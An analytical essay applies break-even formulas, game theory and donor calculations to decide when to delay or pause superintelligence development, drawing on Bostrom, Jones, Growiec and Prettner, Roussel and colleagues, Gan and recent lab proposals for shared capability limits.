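Few people who want to delay AI want to give it up for ever. Suppose safety research reduces the risk by a share r of its current level each year. Ignoring the value of the years spent waiting, delay pays while the chance of success grows faster than people die. At a risk of p, waiting a year adds rp to the chance of success. But a share m₀ of the people who would have benefited die first, which loses m₀(1 − p). The two are equal when

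p* = m₀ / (m₀ + r)

With m₀ at 2.5% and r at 10%, the break-even risk is 20%. At a 30% risk, a year's delay adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success and loses the equivalent of 1.75 points, so waiting is better. At a 10% risk, it adds 1 point and loses the equivalent of 2.25, so launching is better.

Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live while they wait and lets the risk fall continuously, which lowers the break-even risk to 18.6%. The correction is small because 40 years is small compared with 1,400. If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk would be about 6%.

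Someone who puts the risk at 50% should therefore prefer launching now to never launching, but waiting and launching later is better than both. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to the break-even level. The table lists some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
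|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, unless the risk is around 70% or more. If the risk falls by 99% a year, some delay is worthwhile even when the risk is small, but the safety work is nearly finished within a year. The longest waits are justified at rates between these extremes, because waiting then reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile but takes a long time to do so.

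The 2.5% death rate is too high for judging a short delay. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The model's constant rate gives the right average life expectancy but spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today will die decades from now. At a death rate of 0.8%, with the risk of catastrophe falling by 10% a year, delay is worth it if the risk is above about 7%, instead of 20%. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so 7% is too low for judging a delay of several decades.

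The break-even risk also varies by person. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so gains from a year's delay if the catastrophe risk is above 0.7%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the threshold is 50%. Bostrom concludes that the old and the ill should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

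### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits the further off they are. Adding a discount rate of 3% a year to both m₀ and m₁ lowers the risk threshold between launching now and never launching from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are in the distant future. The effect on delay is smaller. With the risk falling by 10% a year, the break-even risk drops from 18.6% to 15.1%, and the best wait at a 50% risk grows from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

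Discounting has the opposite effect if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now, because waiting postpones the improvement. If that life were infinitely good, delay would be worth it only above a catastrophe risk of 19% without discounting and 34% with it. At a 50% risk, waiting would still be better than launching immediately, because it would make people more likely to reach that life.

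Bostrom also allows for risk aversion, meaning that an extra year of life matters less to someone who already expects many. With 3% discounting and life after launch twice as good, risk aversion lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50%. By then the risk has fallen to 21%.

The risk aversion is fairly mild and comes from health economics. A person with these preferences would accept up to a 40% risk of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life. In the original choice between 40 and 1,400 years, this risk aversion lowers the threshold only from 97% to 93%.

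### Pausing once the system exists

The analysis so far assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks progress would speed up once developers had a system capable of superintelligence, because they could test the actual system and use it to help with the research. In the main scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and at 2% a year after that. This would bring a 20% risk down to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% a year later.

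If such a system existed today and the third stage brought 5% progress a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months at a 5% risk, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80%. Progress slows down at exactly these points in the scenario, so the precise lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's assumptions about when it slows. The lengths also depend on the death rate. If it doubled when the system arrived, the best pause at a 20% risk would be 6.6 months.

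The same assumptions favour reaching that stage quickly. If the system is five years away, the risk is 20% and safety improves by only 5% a year in the meantime, the best plan is to build it without delay and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice would fail if safety research did not speed up at that stage, or if nobody was willing to pause then.

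Developers could also test the system during the pause. In Bostrom's model of this, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing each test equals the risk at the time. The best policy is to launch after enough passes and continue safety work after failures.

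Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. With a system available today and 5% progress in the third stage, testing raises the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With 10% progress, it cuts the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both results are improvements, because developers launch sooner when the system looks safe and later when it looks dangerous. Bostrom adds that tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

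A real pause could also push development to rivals, leave people exposed to dangers that better AI would have reduced, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden afterwards. It could even become permanent. Suppose the risk is 50% and would fall by 10% a year during a five-year pause. In the basic model, without discounting or risk aversion, the pause is worth it unless the chance that it never ends is more than about 21%.

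### How much risk greater wealth is worth

Bostrom's thresholds are high because AI could bring a much longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk is worth taking for greater wealth. The answer depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At 2, well-being has a ceiling, however much consumption grows. Jones sets the scale by assuming that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This puts well-being today at 6 and the ceiling at 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better.

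In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the benefit of 10% growth. With log utility, this happens after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start, even with log utility.

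The second model has a single risk of extinction at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption infinite | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a coefficient of 2 or 3, a lower death rate matters far more than infinite wealth, because the benefit from extra years of life isn't capped the way the benefit from extra consumption is. Jones and Bostrom therefore disagree less than their figures of 4.9% and 97% suggest. Much of the difference depends on whether AI would greatly extend people's lives.

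According to Bostrom, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's work to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. Both can change the answer a lot. If consumption would never grow without AI, a person with a coefficient of 2 should accept a 14% risk for infinite consumption. Growth of 2% a year halves that to 7%, because people would become richer anyway. If each year of delay cut the risk by 10%, then in Jones's second model, with faster growth but no change in the death rate, delay would be worth it if the risk exceeded about 6% with log utility, or 1.6% with a coefficient of 2.

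*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports more extreme results. In one of its main cases, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%. With log utility, a 45% risk of immediate extinction is worth taking, and even certain extinction would be acceptable if it came at least 42 years after AI took over. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is about one in 100,000.

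That is about 4,000 times lower than Jones's 4.9% for the same coefficient, mainly because the two papers differ over how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be better than death. Well-being is then so close to its ceiling that AI can add almost nothing. In Jones's model, people consume seven times as much as they would need. Using seven in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8%.

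Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with log utility, society should be willing to give up 87.5% of its consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is consistent with accepting a 45% risk, because the 45% comes from comparing risky AI with no AI, while the 87.5% comes from comparing risky AI with safe AI. The 87.5% is much higher than the 1% or more of national output in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, partly because it is the value of removing the whole risk, which no known programme could do.

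### Counting future generations

If future people count as much as those alive now, a delay of a few decades loses very little value. Bostrom made this case in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and later summarised the paper as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. For instance, if civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, so it would roughly break even if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

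The main downside of waiting is then the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. The break-even formula stays the same, but m₀ becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. Growiec and Prettner cite Toby Ord's estimate that the risk by 2100 is about one in six, of which AI contributes 10 percentage points. The remaining 7 points come to about 0.07% a year if spread over a century. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, delay is worth it whenever that risk is above 0.7%.

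The forum post *AI pause can be the best course of action* argues that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%, while accepting that people would die preventable deaths in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, such a pause would be a mistake even if it eliminated the risk, because about 12% of the people who might have benefited would die first. At today's death rate, the pause would have to cut the risk to about 1.3% to be worth it. But if future generations count, a one-point cut is easily worth a five-year delay.

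The gap is even wider for a long delay. Suppose waiting from 2034 to 2100 would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70%. That would be a large gain for future generations, but in Bostrom's basic model it would reduce the average remaining life of people alive at the start from 700 years to about 220, because four-fifths of them would die before the launch.

Future generations would also lose if humanity gave up AI forever. In Jones's second model, with a coefficient of 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate to give the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI halves the death rate, the same reduction raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation also lives longer. Concern for the future is therefore a much stronger argument for delaying AI than for never building it.

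### Replies to Bostrom's paper

Critics have mostly attacked the decision to count only people alive today. One commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that if every earlier generation had followed the same reasoning, they would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it is worth finding out what each part implies.

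The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this defence inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later work. He also objects that the model counts well-being and mostly ignores what people want. He expects most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and thinks anyone planning to build superintelligence should first have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That condition doesn't depend on the size of the risk, so meeting a break-even probability wouldn't satisfy it.

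Bostrom thinks people's concerns for their families roughly cancel out, since parents may want a later launch for their children's sake, but adult children may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. His argument leaves out concern for people not yet born, a concern Häggström says he has.

Another objection is that extinction is worse than the same number of expected deaths. Jones notes that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people feel the two are different. Bostrom's model also does not distinguish a 97% chance of extinction from certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Someone who finds either prospect worse than the average outcome suggests should favor delay at a lower level of risk.

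### Which disagreements come from forecasts

Forecasts of the risk cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. Growiec and Prettner collected estimates of the chance of extinction as of early 2025. Among AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave close to 100%. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies, gave about 10% to 25%. The average forecast on Metaculus was 9% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, including about 8 percentage points from AI. Several of the 2026 estimates in the first section are also near 10%.

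The formulas use the risk of catastrophe if superintelligence were launched now, and none of these figures is quite that. A forecast for 2100 is lower because it includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence and the effect of safety work done before anyone does.

The next table gives the break-even risk for delay, using the simple formula. Delay pays if the risk is higher than the figure shown.

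| Yearly fall in risk from waiting | People alive today, 2.5% death rate | People alive today, 0.8% death rate | Future generations, 0.07% extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | 44% | 6.5% |
| 3% | 45% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 10% | 20% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |

Suppose waiting cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year. Two people who care only about those alive today, and who use the 2.5% death rate, will disagree about whether to delay AI if one puts the risk at 8% and the other at 50%. Better evidence about the risk could settle their disagreement. If both instead give future generations equal weight, they should both want a delay at either estimate.

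Two people can also agree that the risk is 8% and still disagree about delay because one counts future generations and the other doesn't, and no forecast would resolve their disagreement. Much of the gap between Jones's 35% and 4.9% comes from how much people value becoming richer, so a forecast wouldn't resolve that part either.

The rate at which waiting reduces the risk is another forecast, and it can matter more than the risk. If this rate is 1% a year, someone who counts only people alive today, at the 2.5% death rate, should launch now even at a 50% risk, and someone who counts future generations should launch now at a 5% risk. If the risk-reduction rate is 30% a year, both should wait at a 10% risk. A p(doom) figure gives no information about this rate, so two people who compare only their p(doom) figures may miss the reason they disagree.

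## Break-even points for a pause when rivals keep going

The previous section's break-even risks for delaying AI apply to someone who alone decides when the world gets superintelligence, and no company or government is in that position. If one of two rivals pauses, what the other does affects both the remaining danger and whether the paused developer loses its lead. Each rival therefore has two break-even points, one for when the other also pauses and a higher one for when the other keeps racing.

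Suppose two equally advanced states can each race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, each state gets 100 when both make the same choice, and when only one races, it gets 120 and the other gets 80. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. The chance of catastrophe is p if both race, five-sixths of p if only one races, and zero if both pause. The table gives the expected values when p is 30%, with state A's first.

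| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 100, 100 | 60, 90 |
| A races | 90, 60 | 70, 70 |

If B pauses, A gets 100 by pausing and 90 by racing, so A should pause. If B races, A gets 60 by pausing and 70 by racing, so A should race. The same is true for B, so each should pause only if the other does.

If the rival pauses, racing is worth 120(1 − 5p/6), which equals the 100 from pausing when p is 20%. If the rival races, pausing is worth 80(1 − 5p/6) and racing is worth 100(1 − p), which are equal when p is 60%. Above 60%, each state should pause whatever the other does. Below 20%, each should race whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both paused. At 12%, for example, a joint pause gives each state 100 and a race gives each 88, but they need an agreement that makes cheating unprofitable to get the 100.

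In this example, the break-even point for an agreement that nobody could break is zero, because a state loses nothing by pausing. If a state instead loses 5 in delayed benefits, such an agreement is worth signing above a risk of 5%, and the other two thresholds rise to 25% and 75%.

When the risk is between 20% and 60%, each state should do what it expects the other to do. At a 30% risk, pausing gains A 10 if B pauses and loses A 10 if B races, so A should pause if B is more likely than not to pause. At a 40% risk, a 25% chance that B will pause is enough. A state that is sure what its rival will do need not change its choice if its estimate of the risk changes within that range.

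### Thresholds for a frontrunner and a laggard

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar game in which one state may be ahead. They ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be, instead of how likely. Winning the race safely is worth 1, and losing it safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states lose C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that paused has none. A paused state can still win, but a state that races has a speed advantage over a paused rival.

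Let r be the risk from racing, g the speed advantage, and P a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Pausing is then the better choice if

rival pauses: C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−g))(1 − P) − 1

rival races: C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^g − 1)(1 − P) − 1

Applying both formulas to the frontrunner and the laggard gives four thresholds. The capability gap between the states affects these thresholds through P, which is 50% when the states are equal and rises for the frontrunner as the gap widens. The table gives the lowest C at which each state should pause, using the paper's settings for a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty (W = 1, g = 1.5).

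| | Equal rivals | Frontrunner has a 75% chance of winning | Frontrunner has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 8.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 13.8 | 16.8 |

If two rival states are equally matched, one should join the other's pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. To justify pausing alone, it would have to think a catastrophe at least 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good.

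A wider gap lowers the frontrunner's threshold, because a state that will probably win anyway gains little by cutting corners, but it raises the laggard's threshold, because racing is the laggard's best hope of catching up. A joint pause needs both states, so the laggard's threshold determines whether they both pause. That threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.7 across the table.

But a gap between rivals also makes a joint pause less dependent on trust. Two equal rivals who distrust each other may keep racing until C reaches 8.9. When the frontrunner has a 75% chance of winning, it should pause once C passes 3.9, whatever the laggard does, and the laggard should then pause too.

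Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, each state would match the other's choice. In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, which happens in the last column when C is between 1.0 and 3.7. Under their formulas, a race is the only stable outcome up to a C of 1.6 when the states are equal, and up to 3.1 when the frontrunner has a 79% chance of winning. These results don't support their claim that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly equal.

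A moratorium is more easily in a rival's self-interest when losing the race is less damaging or when nobody is confident that a sprint would succeed. For equal rivals, reducing W to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2.

The 15% risk is an assumption. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which, for example, 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. Those surveys asked about AI's overall risk, not the extra risk from racing. Changing the 15% also changes the speed advantage, because the two are proportional in the model. The next table shows the recalculated thresholds for equal rivals, first with that link and then with the speed advantage fixed at its original level.

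| Risk from racing | Linked, rival pauses | Linked, rival races | Fixed, rival pauses | Fixed, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 | 0.3 | 3.1 |

A joint pause becomes easier to support as racing gets more dangerous, whether or not a rival's speed advantage is assumed to grow with the risk it takes. The result for pausing alone is much less secure because it depends on that assumption. If the speed advantage does grow with risk, a state that sets C at 10 should pause alone when racing carries a 15% risk but race when it carries 30%, because the more reckless rival is also much faster. If the speed advantage is fixed, the same state should pause whenever the risk is above a break-even point, which is 3.5% if its rival pauses and 14% if its rival races.

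Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity. Much of this evidence shows that people think a catastrophe is possible, but not how they would weigh one against losing a race to a rival, which is what C measures. The model also has only two states, and Roussel and colleagues expect adding more would make a pause harder to support.

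### How a leader can use its lead

A leader that can't count on its rival to pause too can still pause for as long as its lead lasts. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan examines how best to use that time. The ceiling limits the monthly risk of catastrophe, and the deadline limits how many months any stage of AI development may fall behind development at full speed. Gan sets the deadline at 12 months, how long the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. The model doesn't include the rival's choices.

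The scenario covers takeoff, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

In one class of plans, the leader pauses capability research, moves the freed computing power to safety research, and then resumes its original path at the original pace. If the only aim is to minimise total risk, the best pause is either none or the full 12 months, because each month of safety research reduces the danger from the existing system and the danger still ahead by the same proportion. If the first month of the pause removes more risk than it adds, so does every later month. The case for continuing the pause is even stronger if some of the safety knowledge becomes obsolete as AI advances, because the danger ahead then shrinks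 more slowly than the danger of waiting.

If waiting does other harm, the best pause can be shorter than the lead. But with Bostrom's 2.5% yearly death rate, the best pause at the start of this scenario would be about 26 months. That is longer than the 12-month lead, so the leader should still use all of it.

Gan also calculates when a pause should start, assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period but half of what researchers learn at the beginning is useless by the end. The best 12-month pause then starts at month 9.2 and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, from 75% to 27%. The best start is later if the risk in any month must stay below a limit of about 14%. A pause that starts before month 13.5 doesn't protect the final systems enough, and if it starts after month 15.8, the leader has already exceeded the limit. The best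 permitted start is month 13.5, which cuts the risk by 43.2 points, to 32%. Obeying the monthly limit therefore makes a catastrophe about 5 points more likely overall than the best pause without it.

The month-13.5 result depends on those assumptions. If there is no ceiling, safety research is equally productive throughout, and its results stay useful, the leader should pause immediately, which cuts the risk by 60 points. An immediate pause is still best if takeoff lasts 36 months. With rising productivity and knowledge loss, but still no ceiling, the longer takeoff moves the best time to start the pause from month 9.2 to month 26.1.

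The ceiling in the main scenario is much stricter, at about 5% a month, and no 12-month pause of this kind meets it. A leader could meet it by spending the first year entirely on safety research, then putting all its spare computing power into safety while development resumed. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below 57%, no plan can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. Nobody has measured this productivity, and Gan's figure rests on another judgment by the AI Futures Project.

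### How long an agreement can last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival to the same scenario. This follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader and has less to copy as it gets closer. The table gives the chance of catastrophe for two lengths of takeoff, assuming everyone keeps to the plan and continues safety research during a pause.

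| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk, barely less than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. With a longer takeoff, every pause removes less risk, but their ranking stays the same.

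These figures assume that all danger ends when one country completes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the follower's AI instead remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the risk with an 18-month takeoff is 99% when both race, 94% when the leader pauses alone and 79% after a 24-month joint pause. The joint pause is still the best of the three, but it no longer makes the world safe.

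Gan then asks whether the two countries would keep an agreement to pause. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly races while the other pauses, the racer gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, without evidence for the values placed on survival and strategic control. They are based on a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country races. If that chance were above 34%, a country that trusted the other to pause would do better by pausing too. At 20%, a country would gain by cheating unless inspectors had at least a 32% chance of catching it in time for the other country to respond.

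That gets harder as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing. A follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year in, and 5.7 if it starts two years in. Inspectors therefore have to work faster, which costs more, and after month 18.9 monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The 24- and 36-month pauses in the table would therefore break down early. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when a follower that started cheating could no longer catch up before a 36-month pause ended. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause.

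Doubling the length of takeoff hardly affects the month-18.9 limit, but the limit falls to month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost. In all these cases, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause.

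A higher risk of catastrophe can make an agreement harder to keep. Gan's payoffs use a 10% risk if both countries pause and 40% if both race. With the scenario's figures of 2.3% and 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would not deter cheating until safety research had made racing less dangerous, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. But if the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the countries have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

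### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed conditional restraint in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and that labs would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each limit. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and calls this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

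OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests comparing models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors. Pachocki writes that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. Under the plan described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. That condition concerns a lab's own safeguards, so each lab would still have to decide what to do if a rival crossed the limit first.

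Kaplan also objects that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Labs could game the measure, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Labs have less reason to comply with a limit if they can evade it unnoticed. With Gan's payoffs, cheating that inspectors would catch only 20% of the time is worth 2.76 on average, more than the 2.5 from cooperating. In the game at the start of this section, a state that expected its rival to evade the limit should comply only if the risk was above 60%, instead of 20%.

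## When to fund a campaign for a pause

Donors can't pause AI development themselves. They can pay for lobbyists, advertisements or protests, which may make governments slightly more likely to order a pause. That pause may be well or badly designed, and so may reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. On average, a donation changes the risk by

change in the chance of a pause × average effect of that pause on the risk

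Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%. A good pause, which binds every major developer and leaves time for safety research, would cut that chance by 5 percentage points. A bad pause, which stops careful developers while reckless rivals carry on, would raise it by 2 points. A donor needs to find two break-even points, one for whether making a pause more likely would help at all and one for whether it would help more than the best other use of the money.

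### Whether a more likely pause reduces the risk

Let g be the risk a good pause removes, h the risk a bad pause adds, and b the chance that the resulting pause is bad. The average pause cuts the risk by (1 − b)g − bh, which is above zero if

b < g / (g + h)

If a pause would cut the risk by 5 percentage points when it helps (g) and raise it by 2 when it backfires (h), it reduces the risk on average as long as the chance of backfiring (b) is below 5/7, or about 71%. At a 30% chance of backfiring, a pause cuts the risk by an average of 2.9 points. At 80%, it raises the risk by an average of 0.6 points.

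The campaign's influence does not appear in this formula. Doubling that influence doubles the good the campaign does if b is below 71% and doubles the harm if b is above 71%.

The threshold is lower for donors who count other downsides of a pause or give extra weight to harm. If any pause would also delay benefits that the donor values as much as 1 point of risk, a good pause is worth 4 points and a bad one does 3 points of harm, so the threshold falls to 57%. A donor who weighs harm twice as heavily as an equal gain has a threshold of 5/9, or 56%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, includes extra weight on avoiding harm as one of the attitudes to risk in its model for dividing donations between funds.

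Improving a pause can be worth more than making one more likely. David Gould, a founding director of PauseAI Australia, initially put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15%, on gut feeling, and has since raised that estimate. If the chance is 15% whatever the donor does, drafting work that lowered b from 30% to 25% would cut the risk by about 0.05 points. Raising the chance of a pause by 1 point, with b still at 30%, would cut the risk by only 0.03 points. Michael Dickens's 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, lists writing legislation on extinction risk among his four top projects.

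Campaigners may also have to choose between a better pause and a more likely one. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, talks only about extinction. Its leaders Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for weak policies. Suppose a broader message doubled a campaign's effect on the chance of a pause but raised b from 30% to 50%. The average pause would then cut the risk by 1.5 points instead of 2.9, so the two messages would be about equally good.

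### Whether the campaign is the best use of the money

Suppose giving a campaign $10 million would raise the chance of a pause by 1 percentage point. With b at 30%, the grant would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1% of 2.9 points, or 0.029 points. The donor's best alternative is technical safety research, which would cut the risk by 0.01 points for the same money. The campaign is therefore the better choice if it raises the chance of a pause by more than 0.01/2.9, or 0.34 percentage points.

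Nobody has measured what research achieves, but the inputs in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a student's attempt to value a research career, give a rough figure. The student puts the field's total output at about 15,000 researcher-years and cites a guess that each doubling of that total removes 5% to 10% of the risk. If a researcher-year costs $200,000, $10 million pays for 50, which would cut a 20% risk by 0.005 to 0.01 percentage points. The example uses the higher figure.

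The table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others fixed, before the choice changed.

| Input | Estimate | Campaign does more harm than good | Research is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pause is bad | 30% | Above 71% | Above 57% |
| Risk removed by a good pause | 5 points | Below 0.9 | Below 2.3 |
| Risk added by a bad pause | 2 points | Above 11.7 | Above 8.3 |
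| Rise in the chance of a pause | 1 point | Never | Below 0.34 |
| Risk removed by research | 0.01 points | Never | Above 0.029 |

Any one estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of roughly two to four for research to become the better choice. The estimated rise in the chance of a pause is the most likely to be wrong by that much, because estimates of what a campaign can achieve could easily be off by a factor of ten. Smaller errors can also add up. If the campaign raised the chance of a pause by only half a percentage point and b were 45%, research would be slightly better.

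Most donors give far less than $10 million. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests, lobbying and letter-writing. To break even in this example, his gift would need to raise the chance of a pause by about one in 72,000. An earlier PauseAI US budget was roughly $300,000 a year, which would need to raise the chance by about one in 10,000. Nobody could observe a change that small, so a donor has to estimate it from evidence about each step between the money and the policy.

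Gifts to ControlAI are not tax-deductible, which can raise the break-even point. A donor who would save 30% in tax by giving to research can fund either $10 million of research or $7 million of campaigning at the same after-tax cost, so the campaign has to achieve 43% more per dollar to break even.

### When the catastrophe probability drops out

In the example, a good pause removes a quarter of the risk, a bad one adds a tenth of it, and $10 million of research removes a two-thousandth. If the risk is 10% instead of 20%, all three effects halve. The campaign then cuts the risk by 0.0145 points and research cuts it by 0.005, so the campaign is still 2.9 times as good as research and breaks even at the same 0.34 points. Two donors who put the risk at 10% and 50% should therefore make the same choice if they agree about everything else.

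Dickens puts the risk at around 50%, but that figure does little to explain why he prefers advocating for a pause. He prefers it, even though he thinks a pause is unlikely, because he thinks the other plans for preventing extinction are worse than people believe.

The probability of extinction matters again if the alternative use of the money addresses a different problem. At $4,000 a life, which is within the range the charity evaluator GiveWell gives for its top charities, $10 million saves 2,500 people. To match that, counting only people alive today, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by 0.001 percentage points if the risk of extinction is 20%, or by 0.1 percentage points if the risk is 0.2%.

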